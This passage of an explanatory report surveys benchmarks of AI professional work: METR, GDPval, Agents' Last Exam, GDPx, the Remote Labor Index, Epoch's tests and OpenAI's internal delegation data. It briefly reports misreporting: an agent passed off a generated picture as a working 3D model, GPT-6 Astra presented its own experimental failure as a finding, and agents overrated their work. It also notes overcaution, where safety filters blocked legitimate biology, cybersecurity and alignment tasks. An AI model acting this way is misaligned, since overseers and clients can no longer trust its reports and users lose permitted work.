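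Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Real work tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score, which METR gives as one reason an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study. In follow-up work, their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated METR horizons far exceed those OpenAI and Google find for work inside their own companies.

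Long horizons give some support to the claim of generality. To finish a week's debugging, an agent has to plan, keep track of what it has tried and recover from its mistakes, which are skills that would also be useful to a lawyer or an event planner. The similar growth in other fields suggests that at least some of the improvement carries over. A long horizon therefore makes it more likely that a system can handle long tasks in other fields, but only testing it on those tasks can show that it does.

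METR doesn't treat its time horizons as proof that AI can replace experts, even in AI research, the field its tests resemble most. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By September, METR (2026) considered the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, partly because of its results in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but it was uncertain. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.) Newsroom America reports that a METR study from November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, which suggests that models can greatly speed up expert work before they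 can do all of it.

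## GDPval and other tests built from samples of occupations

Giving one system tasks from many occupations tests its breadth more directly than measuring time horizons in a few technical fields. OpenAI did this with GDPval, a benchmark it released in September 2025, which samples the kind of "economically valuable work" that OpenAI's charter uses to define AGI.

### How OpenAI chose the work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector they looked for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total pay, which gave them 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. To decide whether an occupation was digital, they had an AI model classify each of its tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. An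 occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. GDPval leaves out the non-digital work, which can make up as much as 40% of a qualifying occupation.

People who work in each occupation wrote its tasks. They had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. Each task is based on the writer's own work and consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published a "gold subset" of 220, five for each. Half of the tasks in the gold subset take an expert five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

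### From comparisons to a score

Deliverables such as slide decks have no answer key, so GDPval relies on blind expert comparison. An expert in the occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabeled deliverables, one by a human professional and the rest by AI models. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the main results, each model did every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

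The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties:

score = (wins + ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

Ties count as wins, so a model that wins 40 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 50 scores 50%. By the same rule, the human professionals it was compared with score 60%. Two equally good workers who sometimes tie would both score above 50%, for example 55% each if they tie in one comparison out of ten.

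In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best with 47.6%, so graders preferred the human's work slightly more than half the time. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, and that of GPT-4o, released in 2024, was 12.5%. Opus 4.1 was especially good at appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A single preference score combines these qualities, even though an error in a tax return matters more to the client than its appearance.

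Scores rose quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By July, OpenAI had switched to a variant called GDPval-AA, which rates models on the Elo scale used for chess players. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748 and GPT-5.5 at 1,494. On the standard Elo scale, that gap means Sol would win about 81% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, but it doesn't show how often either model would beat a human professional.

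OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. The news site EconoTimes (2026) points out that this leaves open whether Astra meets the economic standard in OpenAI's definition of AGI. Older models already scored above 80%, so the omission isn't evidence of a bad result. The nearest substitute is a general index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests and included GDPval-AA in an earlier version. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra 61 on this index, the same as Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1.

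### What a score above 50% means

A score of 84.9% means that experts usually rate the model's deliverable at least as highly as a professional's, across a much wider range of work than METR tests. The score is far too high to be an artifact of how ties count, and it is strong evidence of expert-level quality on digital tasks with clear instructions.

GDPval's score measures how a model's work compares with a professional's, not how often that work is good enough to use. An accountant compared with an equally good accountant would lose about half the time, even if every return was fit to file. A model can also win with an unusable deliverable if the human's is worse. Because each comparison is with a single professional's work, the score can't show whether a model is at the 50th or 90th percentile of the profession, as the Levels of AGI scale requires.

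A score of 84.9% also doesn't mean that the model can do 84.9% of valuable work, because GDPval covers only 44 of the 831 occupations for which Patwardhan and colleagues had wage data. The gold subset has five tasks for each of the 44, regardless of the occupation's share of total pay. The average also hides large differences. In the 2025 results, the best models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, but in some occupations every model scored low. Scores were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

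### Missing context, disagreement and rare disasters

GDPval requests include details that a hurried email from a boss would often leave out. To test how much these details help, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, omitting information such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may have improved, but the tasks are still what OpenAI calls "well-specified". GDPval also excludes work that depends on talking to other people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge, which rules out a large part of most office jobs.

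The graders are a second source of doubt, because they agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Random disagreement pulls every score toward 50%, which raises the scores of weak models and lowers those of strong ones. It therefore can't explain a score of 84.9%, though a bias shared by most graders could, such as giving too much credit for polish. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognized a model might have marked it up or down.

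Losses also differ greatly in how much harm they would do. When other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. In 23% of the ratings, they preferred GPT-5's version. But they rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly 1.8% of all its deliverables were catastrophic. The average task was worth about $400, so if a catastrophic mistake costs more than about $22,000, the expected damage per task exceeds the value of the work. These figures describe a 2025 model, and there is no matching rate for the human professionals, who also sometimes make terrible mistakes. Still, a wrong diagnosis and a slightly dull memo count as the same loss in a win-or-tie score.

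Someone therefore has to check the work, and checking takes time. Suppose an expert has the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the model's win rate and H the expert's time to do the task alone. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109, H was 404 and w was 0.39, so T was about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than the expert, but it made the whole process only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% and the same times, the process would be about 2.3 times faster. Most of the remaining time would go to review, which the expert can skip only if the model is reliable enough to trust unchecked.

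### Thirty tasks or a month at work

Thirty GDPval tasks from one occupation might add up to more than a month's work, but completing them isn't the same as working at the job for a month. The model starts each task afresh, with the files and instructions it needs, like the accounting assistant when each job is tested separately. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long-running agents, notes that benchmarks of this kind can't measure whether doing one task helped an agent do the next one better.

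*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) classes GDPval as an "episodic" test, in which a run ends as soon as the agent meets the goal and only the final deliverable counts. It argues that such tests don't measure whether an agent can keep track of dependencies across hundreds of subtasks, recover from unexpected failures and use what has already happened to make better choices. This criticism is somewhat too harsh for GDPval's longest tasks, since 100 hours of work requires keeping track of many dependent steps. But most of its tasks are much shorter, and nothing carries over from one to another.

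Some newer tests connect their tasks more closely. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks in investment banking, law and management consulting, set in 33 "worlds" of about 166 files each. Each world has an average of 14.5 tasks, like the many jobs an employee might do on one project, but each task is still a separate request. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) links professional assignments so that experience from earlier ones can inform later ones, which is much closer to the task sequences in the expert-level criterion.

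### Agents' Last Exam

GDPval's dependence on human graders makes it slow and expensive to run. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses automatic checks instead and covers more fields. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, built it with more than 250 industry experts, who contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. At launch the benchmark had 1,490 tasks in 55 subfields, and 323 of the tasks were still awaiting final review. The team published only 150 tasks to keep developers from training on the rest.

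A suitable task must be a whole piece of work with a result that a computer can check. Adding a color filter to a video is too small, but moving a running cheetah from one video into another qualifies because the agent has to track the animal, cut it out, combine the images and match the colors. "Design an RPG game with monsters" is unsuitable because there is no objective way to check the result. Agents have to rebuild an existing game instead, and a program compares the copy with the original.

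Most tasks have a pass-or-fail check followed by a score. If an agent writes instructions for a cutting machine, for instance, the checker first tests whether the tool would collide with anything, and a collision gives a score of zero. Otherwise the score depends on how closely the finished surface matches the expert's version. For a minority of tasks, such as those that produce video, an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the result.

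Sun and colleagues report both an overall mean score, which gives partial credit, and a full pass rate, which counts only tasks with full marks. The two can be very different. An agent that earns half marks on every task has a mean score of 50% and a full pass rate of zero, while an agent that earns full marks on half the tasks and nothing on the rest scores 50% on both.

In the first results, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 24.0% of tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest, where its mean score was 11.2%. The same agent had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work. An analysis of Claude Opus 4.7's failures attributed about three-quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Sun and colleagues conclude that agents mostly lacked specialist knowledge and often wrote improvised scripts instead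 of using the profession's own software. A programming test would not reveal this lack of breadth.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, compared with 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are almost certainly mean scores rather than pass rates, although OpenAI's table doesn't label them as either. In July, OpenAI listed Claude Fable 5 at 40.5%, which matches the model's mean score in the June rankings reproduced by The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Its pass rate in those rankings is 22.0%.

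Astra probably completed far fewer than 59% of the tasks in full. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists a smaller model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, with a mean score of 55.0% and a pass rate of 29.6%. If Astra's results have a similar spread, it got full marks on about a third of the tasks. That could still be expert level, because full marks require matching one expert's reference closely enough to pass every check, and a second expert might not manage that either.

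Agents' Last Exam covers more kinds of professional work than GDPval, but because it relies on automatic checks, it excludes tasks whose quality only a competent person can judge. METR found models weakest on such tasks. A system could therefore do very well in all 55 subfields and still be poor at deciding what a game should be like.

### Which work should count

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose not to sample the whole economy for GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the few sectors where the most advanced models are worth their high price, and they conclude that a benchmark for tracking those models should test them there. They chose eleven fields: chip design, hardware design, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, quantitative trading, law,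 AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI). They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

They also consider GDPval out of date because its designers wrote the tasks before agents were widely used. That criticism is fair. GDPval is also close to saturation, since several models win or tie more than 80% of comparisons with professionals.

At launch, the best model on GDPx, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%. The benchmark's makers wanted tasks that the best models would rarely solve, so these low scores don't show that AI is far below expert level. In law and finance, where the default grading gives no partial credit, nearly every model scored exactly zero at launch. Some models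 also lost points in biology, cybersecurity and alignment because their safety filters blocked the work.

| Test | How its makers chose the fields | Size | Result in 2026 | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | large sectors of the US economy, then the digital occupations with the highest total pay | 44 occupations, 1,320 tasks | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April) | comparisons with a professional won or tied |
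| Agents' Last Exam | groups of digital occupations from the US government's classification | 55 subfields, 1,490 tasks | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra, September) | almost certainly the mean score, with partial credit |
| GDPx | fields where advanced AI should earn the most | 11 fields, 206 tasks | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November) | score on tasks chosen to be very hard |

Kan and colleagues criticize both GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by share of GDP or from O\*NET, but the two benchmarks chose their fields differently. In Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues explicitly avoided ranking industries by economic size and grouped occupations that use software in similar ways, so that small fields would be included. When they mapped other benchmarks onto their 55 subfields, GDPval covered 16 and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, covered 14. Sixteen major benchmarks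 together missed 13 subfields. The comparison favors Agents' Last Exam because it uses that benchmark's own categories, and an AI model helped with the mapping, but the gaps are large enough to matter.

Such gaps can change the verdict on a system. Suppose a system scores 85% in the 16 subfields that GDPval covers and 20% in the other 39. A test limited to the 16 would give it 85%, while a test that weighted all 55 equally would give it 39%. But a test with wide coverage may have too few tasks in each subfield to establish expert-level performance. The part of Agents' Last Exam designed to cover every subfield has only 55 tasks, one for each.

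The argument for GDPx is convincing for an investor or lab that wants to know which model is ahead, but much weaker as an argument about AGI. A high score would show great depth in eleven lucrative fields, but it would not show whether the same system could process an insurance claim or run a town's planning office. Developers also have the strongest reasons to buy practice material and train their models in the fields where they expect to earn the most, so performance there is likely to overstate performance elsewhere. The industries that GDPx leaves out because they matter less to AI revenue are therefore a better test of generality.

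## Whole freelance projects and real workplace assignments

Freelancers do many kinds of work that GDPx leaves out, such as animation, jewelry design and architectural drawing. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of which people had already completed for pay. The benchmark, also called Remote Labor Index (RLI), comes from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and succeeds only if it returns finished work that a client would accept.

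### Where the projects came from

The team started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They ruled out work that requires physical presence, such as local photography, and work that takes a long time to show results, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out work that judges couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They then advertised for freelancers in the remaining 43 categories, who supplied 550 past projects and were paid an average of $41 for each. The final set, which also includes some work the team found elsewhere online, has 240 projects in 23 categories.

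The projects include drawing a floor plan from a client's sketch, adding music to a voice-over and building an interactive chart for a website. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, a little over a year of full-time work, and had earned about $10 an hour there. GDPval's professionals averaged 14 years of experience. The comparison is a little unfair to the freelancers, since Upwork's records leave out their other jobs and rates vary widely between countries. Still, the standard they set is probably closer to that of a competent working freelancer than that of a leading designer.

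On the other hand, the freelancers chose which samples to sell and had no reason to include failed projects. Their work also sets the standard, so it passes by definition. A second freelancer given the same instructions would surely fail some projects, so people would score below 100% in practice.

### How judges decide

Three judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote. Unlike GDPval's graders, they know which work is the agent's. The agent passes a project if its work meets the client's instructions as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would accept it. RLI's main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects the agent passes.

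Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a design could meet the checklist and still fall below professional standards. They switched to an overall judgment, which took 11.4 minutes on average. That is very quick for work that took a person 11 hours, but one serious flaw is enough to reject a project, and early agents' work had many.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that judges can agree on borderline work, because almost every project failed. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Borderline work is more common now that agents are better. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

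### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Model | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5 at the time. Anthropic published the November results in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, with Fable 5.2 running at high effort.

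In just over a year, the best agent's total rose from about 6 of the 240 projects to about 99, or 41.3%. The margin of error on that score, for a sample this size, is about six percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the rise, though it could easily explain the order of the agents at launch, when Manus beat Grok 4 by a single project.

Part of the rise comes from better harnesses. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticize the work as a demanding client would, because the first agent tended to overrate it. These changes make the 2025 and 2026 scores harder to compare, but they make the later scores more realistic, since a business that wanted the work done would use a good harness too.

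The July tests also set a spending limit of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Since half the projects cost $200 or less when a person did them, an agent can complete a project without saving much money. Mazeika and colleagues measure the savings with "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of the whole set if each project goes to the cheapest worker who can complete it:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, AI cost) / Σ human cost

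If the AI fails a project, its cost for that project is counted as infinite. Suppose the set contains a $200 logo and a $1,000 animation, and an AI can make the logo for $150 but can't make the animation. Its automation rate is 50%, but autoflation is only 4%.

### How projects fail

Across roughly 400 evaluations in 2025, 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files and 15% were inconsistent. Some had more than one of these problems. One project called for an eight-minute video, and the agent produced one lasting eight seconds. In another, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The agents did better at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

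By July 2026, the faults were less obvious. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

A judge has to open the 3D model to catch that kind of fake. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate for earlier models matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models well but greatly overstated the new models' pass rates. An AI judge can therefore help a developer choose between two models, but it can't yet establish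 that either has reached expert level.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, so it couldn't calculate time horizons like METR's. For example, current agents can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

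Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on the work its staff do. In an October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Graders used a list of requirements for each task, based on what Epoch expects of its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

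The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of their submissions. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 produced a crowded, hard-to-read chart, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

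A model that scores 65% may be less than two-thirds of the way to automation. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, the model meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 90%, it meets them all about 35% of the time, and at 99%, about 90% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suggest that models may be meeting the easier ones first, in which case the remaining 35% could take much longer than the first 65%.

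In November, Epoch tested six newer models, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

This verdict slightly understates what models can do. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers keep removing tasks once models master them, no model will ever pass, however much of Epoch's work AI takes over. The share of all staff time spent on tasks that models can do would be a better measure of progress. Epoch is also a single small employer whose staff do research and publishing, so its tests cover a much narrower range of work than RLI's.

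### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often agents succeed at tasks that OpenAI's research staff give them in their ordinary work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

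The rates differed by 54 points between kinds of work, compared with 11 points between the two lengths of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

The tasks OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate also changed over the period, so some of the improvement could come from researchers learning what to delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks and serving code makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved. But changes in the tasks could also hold the success rate down if the tasks became harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026),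 an earlier report from September 6 with the same main title, found that the company's researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the November figures come from a similar classifier, they could be too high, since RLI's automated judge overrated the newest models. The bias may be smaller for code, because a crash is easier to recognize than a ring design that falls short of professional quality.

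In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. These findings are compatible, since a system that can do a three-day task may still fail at most one-day tasks without human help. The second finding matters more for the expert-level criterion because that criterion requires reliability.

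Even an unreliable assistant can be valuable. The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day in October at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at $23,000 a day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

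Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Because it includes supervised work, the 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

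### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

Naam thinks the data from OpenAI and Google show that popular forecasts have greatly exaggerated what AI can do at work. He estimates models' METR-style time horizons from Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and compares them with the horizons implied by the companies' records of their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for matching models. For the best models as of September 1, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, which Naam gives as 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

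Twelve minutes is plausible even for agents that complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks. METR's logistic curve can be drawn through OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, using task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
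| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

With only two points per month, these horizons are very rough, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, they help explain another of Naam's findings, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Success on long tasks rose so much that the curve became flatter, so the 50% horizon grew to 2.6 times its March length while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Most of the improvement is visible only in the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon is needed to see how unreliable the agents still are.

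The size of the gap depends on the success rate in the same way. An internal 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is about a fifth of the 12 hours that Huxiu reported for GPT-6 Astra, and about an eighteenth of a 40-hour work week. Both gaps are large, but much smaller than a factor of 133.

One of three objections Naam records to his own argument is that Epoch's index might not be the ideal measure. This is a serious problem for the exact ratios, because the index doesn't measure hours, and converting it into horizons longer than METR can reliably measure adds more guesswork. It matters less for the basic claim, since the internal horizons don't depend on the index.

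Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little data from Anthropic, which he criticizes for publishing less than OpenAI does. Fable 5.2's score on RLI, about twice GPT-6 Astra's, gives the objection some support. But a lead for Anthropic could explain only why OpenAI's agents fall short of the best models, not why their performance is a factor of 33 below what their own benchmark scores predict.

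The third objection is that some workplace tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to make an idea work that can't work. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This requirement makes the 80% horizon nearly four times shorter under Ord's half-life model, and nearly nine times shorter under his later curve with falling risk. If more than 20% are impossible, neither an agent nor a human expert could have an 80% horizon. This is the strongest of the three objections, and comparing agents with people on the same delegated tasks would show how much it matters.

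The time estimates also measure different people's time, since OpenAI's researchers already know the code and METR's experts don't. If OpenAI's estimates assume that knowledge, a task that takes its own staff 12 minutes might take METR's experts an hour. The ratios are therefore too uncertain to take literally, but agents seem considerably less reliable at real work than their benchmark results suggest. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favoring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

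### What a whole project adds

In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Separate tests of experimental setup and data analysis would have missed this mistake, because the first would have ended before the report and the second would have supplied good data. The accounting assistant could make a similar mistake by explaining a refund that came from its own double entry.

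Many failures on RLI are of this kind. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't check their own work and fix it, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking around a building or playing the game. The second agent that criticizes the work helps because it does some of this checking, but a freelancer has to notice without help that, for example, a door opens into a wall.

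The use of whole projects doesn't explain all of the difference between results on RLI and other tests. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval but completed only 6.3% of RLI's projects. RLI has much more visual and audio work than GDPval, and it measures client acceptance rather than grader preference. Longer RLI projects weren't harder, so the kind of work probably explains more of the difference than the number of steps does.

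RLI also leaves out much of what freelancers do. It excludes jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that depend on a team, such as project management. An agent doesn't have to calm a client who hates the first draft or remember that client's preferences a month later, though both are ordinary parts of expert work over a long series of projects.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to automate all current remote work would probably be general enough to learn new jobs as they arose, provided it hadn't been fitted too closely to the test. They contrast this with the calculator, which replaced human calculators but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. To make overfitting harder, they keep 230 of the 240 projects private. A collection of specialized systems could still pass if its developers had prepared for all 23 categories, but they would have to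 prepare for kinds of work rather than known assignments. A high score would therefore be good evidence of broad professional skill, but a category of work that didn't exist when developers trained the agent would be a better test of learning.

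## A definition by human cognitive abilities

A tester can list the mental abilities people use in their jobs instead of the jobs themselves. A worker whose job disappears can learn another because memory, reasoning and language carry over, so a system with the same abilities might cope with work not yet invented. *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, takes this approach. It defines an AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth of its abilities and its skill in them.

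### From intelligence tests to an AGI score

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of human test results. They looked for tests on which the same people tended to do well and attributed those results to a shared ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the theory, at least implicitly.

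Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten domains worth ten points each, so a perfect score is 100%.

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predicting what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | finding the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solving competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
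| On-the-spot reasoning | finding the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | adding a number to a short list, then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling the plot of a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil; not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | spotting a rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
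| Speed | reading a passage quickly with full comprehension | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

(Some versions of the paper give GPT-5 58%.)

Each domain is a group of narrower abilities with their own pass marks. Mathematics has five areas worth two points each, with one point for basic ability and one for proficiency. Science, part of general knowledge, is also worth two points. A system earns both by getting top marks in two of physics, chemistry and biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which test American high-school students on university-level material. For induction, the system solves pattern puzzles called Raven's Progressive Matrices, once in pictures and once in words. On each version, it earns no points for a score below the human median, one point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two points at the 90th percentile or above.

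These standards are higher than "well-educated" suggests. The top mark on an Advanced Placement exam often places a student in roughly the top fifth of candidates, and only one person in ten reaches the 90th percentile on Raven's puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every domain, not just someone with a college degree, so most graduates would score lower.

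The definition specifies tasks but doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Graders should rephrase the questions in case the model has memorized the answers. This makes the definition harder to saturate than a benchmark, but two careful graders may give the same system different total scores.

### The missing memory

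GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from seven domains, mainly reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing. GPT-5 did not improve on speed or either kind of long-term memory.

Memory storage is the ability to retain new information from experience. A tester might introduce a system to several fictional people, or teach it a named cipher, and then test it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The test runs in a new session with external tools turned off, so the system can't reread the conversation. Both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the context in every interaction. In the accounting office, such an assistant would forget the client's change of address as soon as the session ended.

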